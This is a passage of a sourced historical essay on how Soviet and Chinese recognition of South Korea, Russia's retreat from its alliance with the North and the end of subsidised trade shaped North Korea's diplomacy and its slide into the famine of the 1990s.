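The nuclear threat was the most credible, because North Korea could continue its work at Yongbyon without Soviet help. But it was not purely a response to Moscow's recognition of the South, since the Los Angeles Times had reported in June that North Korea had been hinting for months that it might leave the NPT. Recognition gave Pyongyang a justification it could state openly.

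North Korea carried out Kim Yong Nam's threat only years later. It signed a safeguards agreement in January 1992 and did not announce its withdrawal from the NPT until 12 March 1993. By then its complaints were about inspections and American military exercises. It suspended the withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The delay makes it hard to treat Soviet recognition as the direct cause.

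Recognising the Soviet republics would have been easy and would have embarrassed Gorbachev, who was trying to hold the union together. But it would also have provoked North Korea's main supplier of oil and arms, and the republics' governments could give nothing in return. There is no sign that North Korea recognised any republic while Moscow still objected. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, partly to save the union, Pyongyang promptly supported them. After they failed, its ambassador in Moscow called the upheaval an internal Soviet affair.

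The threat over the islands was weaker still, since Japan had no use for North Korea's endorsement. Radchenko, whose study follows the relationship up to 1993, mentions no such endorsement. Pyongyang did act on Kim's milder statement that it would deal with Japan without regard to Soviet interests. Kim Il Sung received a Japanese political delegation before the end of September, and a joint declaration led to talks on diplomatic relations. South Korea then worked to slow those talks, according to diplomatic records described in Jiji Press' *盧泰愚政権「日朝進展を制止」 90年の金丸訪朝で警戒強める*. Roh had favoured better ties between Pyongyang and Tokyo in 1988, but with Moscow's recognition secured or near, his government had less reason to want the North to gain recognition in return.

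### The three billion dollars

South Korea's package for the Soviet Union came to $3 billion, nearly all of it credit. Jeong (1992), in *Economic Cooperation between South Korea and the Soviet Union*, breaks it down as follows:

| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| Export credit for South Korean consumer goods and raw materials | $1.5 billion |
| Cash loan | $1 billion |
| Finance for other imports from South Korea, which Weathersby identifies as capital goods | $0.5 billion |

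Two-thirds of the money could therefore be spent only on South Korean products. Weathersby adds that Seoul had to borrow what it lent.

Accounts disagree about when the two governments agreed on the sum. Weathersby says Moscow gave recognition in exchange for it, which suggests September 1990. Asia Economy's *No Tae-woo Opens Door to 'Northern Diplomacy', Holds Summit with Gorbachev* says Roh promised it when he visited Moscow in mid-December, while Radchenko links it to Gorbachev's visit to the South Korean island of Cheju in April 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea* reported in August 1991 that Seoul had promised the money "earlier this year", and a list of monitored Soviet broadcasts from January 1991, posted by The Black Vault, mentions talks in Seoul between delegations led by the Soviet deputy premier Yuri Maslyukov and a senior adviser to Roh.

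Roh most likely raised the prospect of billions in May 1990, discussed support with Gorbachev in December and settled the terms through Maslyukov's talks in January 1991. When Moscow announced recognition, North Korea's party newspaper accused it of selling out an ally for $2.3 billion, which also suggests that the final figure came later. If so, Gorbachev gave up his best bargaining asset by recognising South Korea before he had a firm agreement on the money.

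Moscow received only part of the promised credits. South Korea had paid out $500 million in cash by the August 1991 coup, by Jeong's account, and it suspended the credits when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia later had trouble repaying what it owed. According to Kim (1996), in *한·러 방산협력추이와 시사점*, a Korean study of arms cooperation, Russia offered in January 1994 to repay with weapons, including tanks and missiles, and Seoul put the unpaid balance at $1.47 billion.

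It is less clear what military concessions Moscow made in return. Weathersby describes an abrupt end to military aid as a condition of the money. Joo (2000), in *DPRK-Russian Rapprochement and Its Implications for Korean Security*, writes more narrowly that Seoul asked Moscow to stop supplying offensive weapons. Joo's account fits the Soviet documents better. Soviet military aid to North Korea had risen from 321 million rubles in 1981–85 to 1.6 billion in 1986–90, and a policy paper that Gorbachev approved in April 1991 allowed it to continue if the weapons were strictly defensive. That September a Russian official was still threatening to stop deliveries of MiG-29 fighters, so they had probably not yet ended.

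### Kunadze's warnings

For about a year after recognition, Moscow and Pyongyang tried to limit the damage to their relations. Gorbachev sent Kim Il Sung a letter addressing him as "comrade", and Kim received Kapto warmly without mentioning the quarrel. Radchenko suspects that Kim knew China was also talking to Seoul and that he did not want to alienate both patrons at once.

The failed coup shifted power from Gorbachev to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, which was still a Soviet republic. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, wanted Russia to join the West and saw old clients such as North Korea as an embarrassment. On 11 September 1991 a North Korean diplomat asked the Russian foreign ministry to arrange meetings for his ambassador with Kozyrev and Yeltsin, and to send a delegation to Pyongyang. The Russian official promised only to pass the requests on.

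Nine days later Deputy Foreign Minister Georgii Kunadze summoned the North Korean ambassador, Son Song Pil. North Korea had still not accepted the safeguards that the NPT required. According to Kunadze's own notes, *Record of Conversation between F.G. Kunadze and Son Seong-Pil* (1991), he told Son that this obligation was unconditional and that further delay could affect work on the nuclear power station, the supply of MiG-29s and, later, fuel. He also complained that North Korea's debt was approaching 3 billion rubles.

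Son answered that safeguards were a matter between North Korea and the IAEA. He said his government would sign a safeguards agreement if the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, and would move towards signing if the international pressure stopped. Kunadze replied that the 1961 treaty with Moscow was the best guarantee against an American nuclear attack.

The Russians also wanted South Korea to know about these warnings. In November Kunadze advised the chairman of the Russian parliament, who was about to visit Seoul, to tell the South Koreans that Russia would end military and nuclear cooperation with the North if it kept refusing inspections. When Kozyrev went to Seoul in March 1992, he got the South Koreans to agree to release the suspended credits, of which Russia would inherit 75 percent. In his summary of the trip, Kunadze noted that Seoul was grateful for Russia's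 firmness but worried about Moscow's remaining military contacts with Pyongyang. He thought those contacts were not worth keeping if they antagonised Seoul.

North Korea signed its safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992, four months after Kunadze's warning. Russian pressure may have contributed, but the United States had meanwhile announced the removal of its nuclear weapons from South Korea, which met one of Son's main demands. Radchenko thinks this and the cancellation of a military exercise mattered more, and the timing supports his view.

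### Yeltsin disowns the defence clause

In February 1992 Russia's leading institute for Asian policy recommended that Russia "stand on two legs" in Korea. It proposed letting North Korea repay its loans in goods and adding a stop in Pyongyang to Yeltsin's planned trip to Seoul. Yeltsin did not add the stop. Kunadze later told Radchenko that it had no political purpose, that a direct flight between Seoul and Pyongyang was practically impossible, and that Yeltsin instinctively disliked the North Koreans.

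Yeltsin arrived in Seoul in November 1992 with about 60 Russian businessmen and asked for investment. The Los Angeles Times (1992) predicted a cool reception, since Hyundai had put $100 million into a Russian forestry project and met with broken promises. His proposals included a gas pipeline costing more than $20 billion, which would have had to cross North Korea. He also announced in Seoul that Russia would not honour the promise of military aid in its 1961 treaty with North Korea. Fourteen months earlier, Kunadze had told Son that this treaty was North Korea's best protection. "Today we are not going to render such assistance," Yeltsin said, and he called for the treaty to be annulled or seriously revised.

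Kunadze went to Pyongyang in January 1993 and proposed an exchange of memoranda stating that Russia would intervene only if North Korea suffered an unprovoked attack. When the North Koreans showed no interest, he told them that Russia would interpret its treaty with North Korea that way regardless, and would itself decide who the aggressor was. Joo notes that the Russian foreign ministry avoided renouncing the treaty because that required a vote in parliament, where the opposition was strong. The treaty remained formally in force until 1996, but neither Korea could expect Russia to fight under it any longer.

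Moscow had plainly abandoned North Korea. Kim Yong Nam had said Pyongyang would treat the treaty as void, but it did not. In 1997, during talks on a replacement, it was still asking for a clause on automatic military intervention.

### The nuclear sanctions

After North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, Yeltsin suspended nuclear cooperation by a decree of 19 April 1993. Russia stopped training North Korean specialists, supplying reactor fuel and working on the power station, by then planned as three light-water reactors. Kunadze calculated the cost to Russia as $185,000 in lost fuel sales and $15,000 for servicing a cyclotron, a research particle accelerator. He also expected that Russia would never recover the $1.75 million North Korea owed for surveys of the power station's site.

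As those small sums show, Moscow had little left to cut. The fuel was for the old Soviet research reactor, not the home-built one that produced plutonium, so the sanctions could not interrupt the work that had caused alarm. The power station mattered more to Pyongyang, but after seven years the project had not gone beyond surveys. Kunadze reported that the North Koreans had responded with restrained regret.

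The North Koreans were already turning to Washington. American and North Korean negotiators agreed on a joint statement on 11 June 1993 and issued it the next day, and Pyongyang suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia had no part in those talks or in negotiating the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Kapto complained in his memoirs that the Americans had taken every diplomatic position in the dispute. Joo reports that Washington at first favoured Russian reactors for North Korea, but South Korea insisted on its own design. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Aleksandr Panov then threatened to boycott the consortium supplying the reactors if Russia was offered only a secondary role.

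### Did Russia throw away its influence?

Radchenko argues that Russia made itself irrelevant. In his view, subsidies had to end, but breaking off political dialogue was "entirely a matter of choice". Kim Il Sung wanted to trade inspections for security and better relations with Washington, and Moscow could have helped to arrange the exchange but gave him ultimatums instead. Radchenko also points out that when the foreign ministry assessed the 1993 sanctions, it counted the dollars Russia would lose but did not seriously consider the loss of influence.

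Kunadze disagreed when Radchenko asked him about this in 2014 and 2015. "They had no money to pay for our supplies," he wrote, and Russia could no longer provide them on credit. North Korea had also refused even to begin talks on its debts. He regretted, however, that policy towards North Korea had become entangled in Russian domestic politics, where Yeltsin was fighting communists who admired Pyongyang.

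Kunadze is right about the money. According to Joo, North Korea first officially pledged to repay its debt in October 1997, and *Roadblock Removed* (Toloraya, 2012) reported that the two countries settled it only in 2012. But the unpaid debt does not explain Moscow's political decisions. Replying to the requests of September 1991 would have cost Moscow nothing, and neither would staying silent in Seoul about the defence treaty. Yeltsin had a financial motive for speaking out, since he was seeking South Korean loans, but this brought in little money.

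Radchenko is less convincing on how much Russia could have achieved. The Soviet Union had not persuaded North Korea to accept safeguards between 1985 and 1990, when it was supplying more arms than ever and had a power station to offer. By 1991, Kim most wanted an American promise not to attack, which Moscow could not give him. Radchenko raises the objection that better relations after Vladimir Putin's visit in 2000 did not end the nuclear programme. He answers that by then North Korea had far more to give up and would have demanded more in return.

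Russia probably lost a role as mediator in the talks, and a chance to reassure Pyongyang, rather than the power to stop the nuclear programme. It could not easily regain that role. In April 1996 a Russian deputy premier took a personal message from Yeltsin to Pyongyang. Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father, expected the communists to win Russia's coming election and neither met the envoy nor replied.

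## Beijing makes peace with Moscow and recognises South Korea, 1985–1995

China recognised South Korea in August 1992, almost two years after the Soviet Union did. Kim Il Sung had lost the leverage to prevent this well before then. That leverage came from China's fear that he might side with Moscow, and the fear faded between 1985 and 1989, while Chinese aid was still arriving.

### Deng's instructions, 1985–1989

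In 1982 China had named three obstacles to better relations with the Soviet Union: Soviet troops in Mongolia, Soviet troops in Afghanistan and Vietnamese troops in Cambodia. When Gorbachev took power in March 1985, he said he wanted relations with China to improve greatly. In June Deng Xiaoping told China's Central Military Commission that he no longer thought war was imminent. In October Deng sent word through Romania's president that he would meet Gorbachev if Vietnam left Cambodia, and on 23 November Gorbachev replied favourably.

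Three weeks later Deng called in senior colleagues to discuss North Korea. In 1983 he had readily agreed when Kim asked China to train a division of MiG-21 pilots. Now the North Koreans wanted those pilots to stay in China for another five years and then fly the aircraft home. Deng refused, according to Shen Zhihua's 2018 study of the alliance, which draws on an unpublished collection of recollections by Chinese party officials. He said North Korea must not think it could have whatever it asked for. He added that China had put great effort into helping Vietnam, Albania and North Korea, and had fallen out with the first two. It should try not to fall out with North Korea as well, but should be ready to do so.

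China still provided aid. In 1985 it promised 150 million yuan a year in economic and military aid for five years from 1986, and it later extended the arrangement to 1995. But Kim could no longer get more Chinese aid by turning to Moscow, as he had in 1960, when a smaller move toward Moscow brought a Chinese loan within months. He visited Gorbachev in October 1986 and received far more Soviet military aid than before. In June 1987 Deng told Japanese visitors that better relations between Moscow and Pyongyang were "not a bad thing". When North Korea asked China for $500 million in military aid in May 1988, China politely declined.

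China also had more to gain from the South every year. It traded about equally with the two Koreas in 1984, but a year later its trade with the South was more than twice its trade with the North. The figures below come from Shen's 2018 study, except those for 1991, which The Christian Science Monitor reported in *China to Recognize South Korea*. Shen also gives a lower 1992 figure for the South, $6.4 billion.

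| Year | China's trade with North Korea ($ million) | China's trade with South Korea ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 677 | 188 |
| 1984 | 498 | 443 |
| 1985 | 488 | 1,161 |
| 1990 | 483 | 3,821 |
| 1991 | 609 | 5,800 |
| 1992 | 697 | 8,218 |

In July 1987 Deng wrote that China could no longer put off normal relations with South Korea. Shen (2025), in *The Transformation of China's Perception and Policy about South Korea (1978-1992)*, thinks he meant economic relations, because that November the party's foreign affairs group still allowed only indirect trade. In March 1988, soon after Moscow announced that it would leave Afghanistan within ten months, Beijing authorised direct trade, starting with Shandong province. That July Deng wrote that China could move faster than planned and called relations with the South an important chess piece. In November Chinese officials told North Korea's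 foreign minister that China would probably have to exchange trade offices with Seoul.

Deng gave his plainest instruction in April 1989, when the party leader, Zhao Ziyang, was about to visit Pyongyang. Zhao was to tell Kim that China had passed up good opportunities in South Korea for North Korea's sake, had fallen behind the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, and could not continue to do so. If Kim asked whether China would stop at trade, Zhao was to say that China would consult Kim before taking any political step. Gorbachev visited Beijing the next month, and he and Deng declared relations between their countries normal.

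Shen argues that North Korea, more than the Soviet Union, was always the main obstacle to China's relations with Seoul. Before 1989 the two obstacles are hard to separate, because Kim leaned towards Moscow whenever China approached the South. Once leaning towards Moscow no longer mattered, Kim could still complain, but he had no obvious way to punish China for ignoring him.

### A buffer again

In June 1989 Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and Western governments imposed sanctions. Deng blamed Western propaganda for the unrest, and Chinese leaders began to warn of "peaceful evolution", their term for Western efforts to bring down communist governments without war. That autumn the governments of eastern Europe began to fall. Kim visited Beijing in November and asked China not to open a trade office in Seoul. Jiang Zemin, who had replaced Zhao, told him their countries'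 friendship had been "forged with blood" and agreed to postpone the office.

Liu Yazhou, an army officer involved in the contacts with Seoul, wrote to Chinese leaders in January 1990 that anyone who wanted to conquer China would have to conquer North Korea first. He thought a coup there was possible. Deng made a similar argument that September, saying that if North Korea collapsed, China would be on the front line against the United States, Japan and South Korea. He wanted to put off recognising the South for two, three or even five years.

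Kim met the Chinese leaders in Shenyang on 11 September 1990, eight days after Shevardnadze's disastrous talks in Pyongyang. He asked them not to recognise South Korea until the United States had recognised the North, and Jiang promised they would not. In return, Kim accepted the trade offices he had opposed for two years. China and South Korea signed the trade office agreement in October.

North Korea was valuable to China again, but Kim had less leverage than in the 1960s, when he could punish a particular Chinese decision by moving towards Moscow. Beijing now feared the collapse of his regime, but he could not credibly threaten collapse to block a trade office. China could help him survive while doing business with the South. Its postponement of the trade offices in November 1989 lasted only until the following March, when Jiang told Kim in Pyongyang that they could not be stopped. In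 April Vice-Premier Tian Jiyun became the first Chinese leader to receive a South Korean visitor, the president of the company Sunkyong, whose chairman was related to President Roh Tae-woo by marriage.

### Two seats at the United Nations

North Korea had long proposed that the two Koreas form a confederation and then join the United Nations with a single seat. It argued that two seats would make the division of the country permanent. South Korea wanted two seats, and by the autumn of 1990 it had far more support. It had diplomatic relations with 142 states, while North Korea had relations with 101, 84 of which also recognised the South. In that year's General Assembly, speakers from 71 countries supported two seats and none supported the North's plan.

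South Korea threatened to apply for UN membership alone. Moscow had just recognised it and was unlikely to veto its application, so the remaining obstacle was a possible Chinese veto. Lee's *Intense Diplomatic Battle Over Simultaneous UN Membership of South and North Korea* describes South Korean files that show how much of Seoul's lobbying was aimed at Beijing. According to South Korean recollections cited by Shen, China let Seoul know in October 1990 that it would not use its veto, and asked for a year to persuade Pyongyang.

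Kim was still resisting in April 1991, when he said publicly that anyone who joined the United Nations separately would bear responsibility before history for Korea's division. Premier Li Peng visited him in early May and said China would find it difficult to object if South Korea applied again that year. Kim answered that North Korea was looking for a solution and would not put China in a difficult position. On 27 May his government announced that it would apply for its own seat.

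The North Koreans then worried that the South's application would pass and the United States would veto theirs over nuclear inspections. They wanted China to veto the South's application if that happened. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen travelled to Pyongyang in June and explained that the major powers had agreed to put both applications in one resolution. The General Assembly admitted both states without a vote on 17 September 1991.

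UN membership gave North Korea some protection by confirming it as a separate state just after West Germany had absorbed East Germany, which was partly why Beijing wanted the North to join. Membership also made it easier for China to recognise the South. Because Beijing insisted that there was only one China, recognising two Korean governments had been awkward while its own ally maintained that there was only one Korea. Pyongyang had now given up that position, so recognising Seoul no longer set a precedent that Taiwan could use.

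### "Brothers but not allies"

Kim made his last visit to China in October 1991. He repeated his request that Beijing wait for Washington, and the Chinese leaders again assured him that it would. But Deng also told him that the two countries were "brothers but not allies" and should follow the five principles of peaceful coexistence, rules on sovereignty and non-interference that China applied to its relations with any state. A few days later, Jiang told a visiting Japanese party delegation that China and North Korea were not allies.

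China's 1961 treaty with North Korea, which promised immediate military help, was still in force, and China did not ask to change it. Ilpyong Kim (2002), in *China's Role in Korean Reunification*, concludes that China would not honour the treaty if North Korea started a war, but would send troops if the South or its allies attacked. Russia came to read its own treaty with North Korea in much the same way, but Yeltsin also publicly disowned the defence clause. Chinese leaders did not disown theirs, so South Korea and the United States still had to consider that China might send troops.

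Shen's 2018 study also repeats a claim that Kim Jong Il asked in late 1991 for Chinese support if his army "taught the South a lesson", and that Jiang refused. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from one scholar's interviews with unnamed Chinese sources. The refusal would, however, fit what Deng had been saying since 1987.

### Baker refuses cross-recognition

Before China recognised South Korea, Qian tried to get American recognition for the North in exchange. In November 1991 he proposed this form of cross-recognition to the American secretary of state, James Baker, who flatly refused.

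The Americans were more concerned with North Korea's nuclear programme. According to the National Security Archive (2017), President George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in September 1991 laid the foundation for a diplomatic effort to make North Korea give up reprocessing and uranium enrichment. US recognition was one of the few things Washington could offer in those talks, and Baker would have been giving it up for Chinese recognition of Seoul instead. He also had little need to offer Beijing anything in return for that. *China und Südkorea kommen sich erneut näher* (1991), in the German journal *China aktuell*, was already reporting that Beijing would gladly establish relations with Seoul and that North Korea was the only obstacle.

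Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu raised the idea again in Washington in March 1992. The Americans told him that the two recognitions could not be linked and that the nuclear question came first. Japan's talks with North Korea were stuck on the same question. South Korea was not much help either, because it had grown wary of those talks as they progressed (Yun, *The Roh Tae-woo Administration's Nordpolitik*, 2025).

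Cross-recognition would probably have been easier to get ten years earlier, when Moscow and Beijing could both still offer recognition of the South in exchange. Pyongyang opposed it then because it would confirm the division of Korea, and China was still rejecting it in November 1983 out of regard for North Korea. Moscow recognised the South in 1990 in return for credits. Beijing was about to recognise the South too, after Washington had twice declined to offer something in return.

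### Recognition, January to August 1992

Early in January 1992 Li Peng told officials to find a way to recognise South Korea while helping the North to save face. From 10 January the party newspaper, the People's Daily, quietly began calling the country Hanguo, the name Seoul used, instead of "South Chaoxian", which implied that it was the southern part of Pyongyang's Korea. On 23 January Tian Jiyun told a South Korean businessman, Chang Chi-hyuk, that China had decided to establish relations. When Chang reported this in Seoul, officials could hardly believe it.

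On 13 April Qian and his South Korean counterpart, Lee Sang-ock, agreed to start negotiations. That week China's president, Yang Shangkun, was in Pyongyang for Kim's eightieth birthday and told him the news. Kim asked for one more year, saying that relations with the United States and the South were changing and a new situation might emerge.

Kim had reason to think so. A senior North Korean official had held talks with the Americans in New York in January, the two Koreas' December agreements had taken effect in February, and North Korea's parliament had ratified the safeguards agreement days before Yang arrived. As long as China had not recognised Seoul, Kim could hope that the United States would recognise North Korea in exchange. According to Shen's 2018 study, the Chinese gave no clear answer to his request. In practice they refused it by opening negotiations with the South on 13 May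 and concluding them in June. China had consulted Pyongyang before earlier changes in its Korea policy, but this time it informed Kim of a decision it had already made.

Qian flew to Pyongyang on 15 July with a message from Jiang. In his memoir, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *When late diplomat Qian Qichen had to give North Korea's leader … bad news*, Qian calls the meeting the shortest he could remember between Kim and a Chinese delegation. Kim said he had heard the message clearly and that China could decide its own foreign policy. He glanced at the presents and left, and there was no banquet. In Shen's account, Kim also said that North Korea would keep to socialism and overcome its difficulties by itself.

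The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Beijing on 24 August. South Korea recognised the People's Republic as the only legal government of China, according to Asia News Network's *Old ups and many recent downs in Korea-China ties*. Taiwan broke off relations with Seoul the same day, and Deseret News reported that China would get Taiwan's six-storey embassy compound. The Christian Science Monitor cited reports that South Korea would lend China about $2 billion in connection with the deal, but Shen writes that Seoul opened the negotiations by saying it had no preconditions, and his account of the talks does not mention such a loan.

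China was still giving North Korea aid and had kept the defence treaty, so The Independent went too far in calling the country "virtually friendless" apart from Cuba and a few poor African states. But Beijing had broken an assurance it had given Kim twice, so it too had abandoned him, though less severely than Moscow had. Kim received no American or Japanese recognition in return.

### Why Beijing did not wait

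It is still unclear why China decided in January 1992 to recognise South Korea, after its leaders had promised the previous October not to. The papers that would settle the question remain closed, so historians rely on memoirs, official chronologies and participants' recollections. Shen lists eight explanations that scholars have offered.

Several explanations account better for why China wanted relations with Seoul than for why it acted when it did. *Why China Normalized Relations with South Korea, 1989-1992* considers the South's value to Deng's modernisation programme decisive. Trade was certainly a powerful motive, but it grew by 85 percent between 1989 and 1991 without an embassy in either capital, so it did not obviously require one by 1992. China's wish to isolate Taiwan, which lost its last embassy in Asia when Seoul changed sides, was just as constant and does not explain the timing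 either. The same article points out that Moscow's example made recognition easier to defend. But both Moscow's recognition of Seoul in September 1990 and the two Koreas' entry into the UN came before the promise of October 1991.

Deng's victory over Chen Yun and other party elders who wanted a more cautious policy is another possible explanation, but the timing counts against it. Li Peng had given his instruction and the People's Daily had changed its vocabulary before Deng began the tour of southern China, on 18 January 1992, that turned the contest in his favour.

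Of the explanations for China's recognition of South Korea, the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 fits the dates best. Deng had said in September 1990 that the Soviet Union, for all its problems, could still hold the United States back. After it collapsed, Chinese leaders expected to become the main target of peaceful evolution, with a weak North Korea as their buffer. South Korea was the American ally least hostile to them. It had not supported the sanctions after Tiananmen, and Roh had sent the Chinese leaders a sympathetic letter. Recognising Seoul might keep it out of a front with Washington and Tokyo, and might also give Beijing some influence over how Seoul treated the North. This account explains why fear of the West made China delay recognition in 1990, when the Soviet Union still shared the pressure, and hurry it in 1992.

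Shen's own explanation rests partly on two agreements the Koreas reached in December 1991. On 13 December they signed an agreement on reconciliation and non-aggression, and on 31 December they agreed on a declaration to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. Deng had said in 1985 that relations with Seoul would depend mainly on talks between North and South, and Shen thinks Beijing now considered that condition met. If he is right, Kim weakened his own case for delay by reaching these agreements with Roh.

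Shen also argues that China expected the United States and Japan to recognise the North soon afterwards. This is harder to accept, because China opened negotiations even though Baker had refused in November and Washington had refused again in March. Shen's last point, about Roh's term, is more convincing. South Korea would elect a new president in December 1992, and Beijing could not be sure of the winner's policy. The year Kim asked for in April would have run past the end of Roh's term in February 1993. This deadline helps to explain why China turned Kim down, but everyone had known about it for years, so it does not explain the change of mind in January.

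The Soviet collapse and the Korean agreements came within weeks of each other, so their timing alone does not show which mattered more in China's decision to recognise South Korea. The collapse seems the more likely cause. Beijing had promised to wait until the United States recognised the North, and the agreements did not bring that recognition, but the collapse gave China a reason to stop waiting. This is an inference, because the clearest surviving statements of Deng's fears date from 1989 to 1991 and none of them gives the Soviet collapse as a reason for recognising Seoul.

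### The Taiwan card

North Korea looked for another rival of China to use as leverage, and in 1995 it turned to Taiwan. Financial News' *Kim Jong Il Was a Copperfield Fan* (2026) describes the evidence, which comes from diplomatic files that South Korea released on 31 March 2026. In May 1995, while Jiang Zemin was preparing to make the first visit to South Korea by a Chinese head of state, a delegation from the Chinese foreign ministry's research institute visited its North Korean counterpart and asked Pyongyang to be careful in its dealings with Taiwan.

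The North Koreans responded by going through the list of Chinese officials due to visit the South. They asked why North Korea should not develop relations with Taiwan if Beijing and Seoul could exchange visits at that level. If Jiang went to Seoul in November, they said, they would have to take some action, and "we cannot rule out even the establishment of diplomatic relations with Taiwan".

Pyongyang's threat concerned Taiwan, the issue on which China was most sensitive, and the Chinese had raised the subject themselves, so they were not indifferent to it. Taiwan had lost its embassy in Seoul three years earlier and had its own reasons to welcome an approach, but it could not replace China as a patron. In 1960 Kim could turn to a neighbouring great power with an army and an oil industry that was ready to sign a defence treaty. Taiwan had money but could not protect North Korea, and recognising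 it would have put at risk Chinese aid and the only defence treaty that still meant much. Pyongyang also made the threat through a research institute, which made it easy to disown.

The South Korean report is a second-hand summary of what Chinese experts told South Korean diplomats, and the Chinese may have wanted Seoul to appreciate the difficulties Jiang's visit was causing them. ROK Drop's *Declassified Documents Show North Korea in the 1990's Threatened to Restore Relations with Taiwan*, a blog post on the files, concludes that Beijing thought the threat was empty. Jiang went to Seoul and met President Kim Young-sam on 14 November 1995, and North Korea did not recognise Taiwan.

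## The end of subsidised trade and the famine, 1990–1999

In 1988 North Korea's foreign trade was about $5.2 billion, and 60 percent of its imports came from the Soviet Union. By 1994 trade had fallen to about $2.1 billion and Russia supplied less than 10 percent of imports, according to Flake (1995), in *International Economic Linkages of North Korea*. Although trade made up only about 13 percent of the economy, the imports included oil and coking coal that the country could not replace, and both its farms and its factories depended on oil.

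### World prices in hard currency

Moscow began to reduce its economic support for North Korea in 1987. After recognising South Korea in September 1990, it demanded that North Korea pay world prices in hard currency, and then the Soviet economy collapsed. According to Haggard and Noland's *Famine in North Korea* (2007), the fall in imports from Russia in 1991 alone equalled 40 percent of North Korea's total imports. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to a tenth of their 1987–90 average.

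North Korea had few ways to earn dollars. In the 1980s it had sold Soviet-designed weapons to both Iran and Iraq during their war. That war was over, eastern European countries were competing for the remaining buyers, and Moscow had stopped passing on newer designs. Borrowing was also difficult because in the 1970s North Korea had bought machinery on credit from Japanese and Western companies, left some of it to rust in warehouses and stopped paying.

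In 1991 the government opened a zone for foreign investors at Rajin-Sonbong, in the remote north-east. It attracted little beyond speculative money from Hong Kong, most of which went into a resort and casino for Chinese tourists. Between 1990 and 1995 North Korea's exports fell by 50 to 60 percent, just when it needed them to pay for goods it had previously received on credit.

### From oil to grain

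North Korea's crude oil imports fell by 87 percent over the decade, from 18.47 million barrels in 1990 to 6.67 million in 1994 and 2.33 million in 1999, according to Kong. Electricity generation fell by a third, from 27.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990 to 18.6 billion in 1999. Kong connects the two declines, but the loss of oil can explain only part of the fall in generation, because much of the country's electricity came from dams and coal. Ageing Soviet equipment and flood damage probably account for some of the rest.

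The loss of oil harmed farming most. Only about a fifth of North Korea's land is fit for crops, and the growing season is short. Since the 1960s the government had tried to grow enough food with tractors, pumped irrigation and unusually large amounts of chemical fertiliser. Soviet aid had helped build the fertiliser plants, which used petroleum products as raw material. The policy was meant to end the need for food imports, but it made the harvest depend on imported oil.

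Without fuel, pumps stopped and tractors stood idle. Fertiliser output fell from 901,000 tons to 738,000 in 1994, and averaged only 521,000 tons a year in the second half of the decade. Farmers had also worn out the soil by planting the same fields continuously, so they could not easily farm with less fertiliser.

It is less clear how quickly the harvests fell. North Korea's own figures, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) largely followed, show about 9 million tons of grain in 1993 and 3.5 million in 1995, the year of the great floods. Kong uses the FAO series and concludes that the end of Soviet aid had no immediate effect on grain. The US Department of Agriculture's estimates start much lower and fall steadily, from 5.08 million tons in 1990 to 3.42 million in 1994.

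Haggard and Noland trust the steady decline, with good reason. In 1991 the government launched a campaign under the slogan "let's eat two meals a day", which would have made little sense if it had 9 million tons of grain. Before 1995 it was resisting foreign pressure over its nuclear programme and had a motive to overstate harvests to avoid looking weak, but once it was asking for aid, it had a motive to understate them. Some of the earlier figures may also include the weight of the husks.

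The size of the shortage is even harder to estimate than the harvest. Haggard and Noland (2008), in *Famine in North Korea Redux?*, found that estimates of the country's annual grain needs ranged from about 3 million to 6 million tons. Three million tons would prevent starvation only if officials distributed the grain almost perfectly, which they did not.

### China ends friendship prices

At first China made up for part of the lost Soviet trade. According to Flake, it supplied about 72 percent of North Korea's imported food, 75 percent of its oil and 88 percent of its coking coal in 1993. But Beijing had announced in 1991 that it would phase out friendship prices over three years, and in 1993 it began asking for cash.

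According to Kong, China sent North Korea 800,000 tons of grain a year up to 1993, about 15 percent of what the country needed, but only 280,000 tons in 1994. Haggard and Noland reproduce different figures: 740,000 tons in 1993 and 305,000 in 1994. By those figures, North Korea's grain imports from all countries fell from 1.09 million tons to 490,000, and China accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop.

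Writers explain the cut in several ways. Kong thinks North Korea simply lacked the hard currency to pay. In *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000*, a study for South Korea's Korea Institute for National Unification, Lee (2005) points to cold weather that damaged China's 1993 maize crop and to a quarrel over North Korea's approaches to Taiwan. According to an article published by the Association for Asian Studies, China demanded cash because it was angry about North Korea's conduct in the 1994 nuclear crisis. Flake adds that Beijing was fighting inflation and found it harder to make its increasingly independent provinces sell grain and oil cheaply.

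The demand for cash and the poor maize crop are enough to explain a sharp fall in 1994, whether or not Beijing also meant to punish Pyongyang. China's total trade with North Korea fell by about 30 percent that year, which suggests that North Korea was generally unable to pay rather than that China was targeting food. Haggard and Noland consider China's behaviour in these years a plausible immediate external trigger for the famine.

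In 1994, unlike in the early 1960s, Kim Il Sung had no second patron to ask for grain. He died that July, and his son Kim Jong Il took over.

### Who lost rations first

Between 60 and 70 percent of North Koreans received their food through the public distribution system, which provided state rations to people who did not farm. Every fifteen days they got coupons to exchange for grain at a state store. Soldiers, miners and workers in heavy industry were entitled to 900 grams a day, and children to between 200 and 300. The state had banned private trade in grain in 1957, so people in the cities had no other legal source.

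The government had been cutting rations for twenty years before the famine. Lee sets out the changes for an ordinary worker:

| From | Daily grain ration (grams) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 700 | Original entitlement |
| 1973 | 608 | Wartime reserves |
| 1987 | 547 | "Patriotic grain" |
| 1992 | 492 | A further 10 percent cut, with the army and heavy industry exempt |

Pyongyang set the rules, but local officials had to find much of the food. Since 1959 the government had wanted each province, and even each county, to feed itself as far as it could. This worked badly for the north-east, a mountainous region of mines and steelworks. In 1993 cold weather reduced the rice and maize harvest in North and South Hamgyong provinces to 59 percent of its 1989–92 average. By official figures, which may well be too high, the two provinces grew about 165 kilograms of grain per person, less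 than the 179 kilograms the average ration required.

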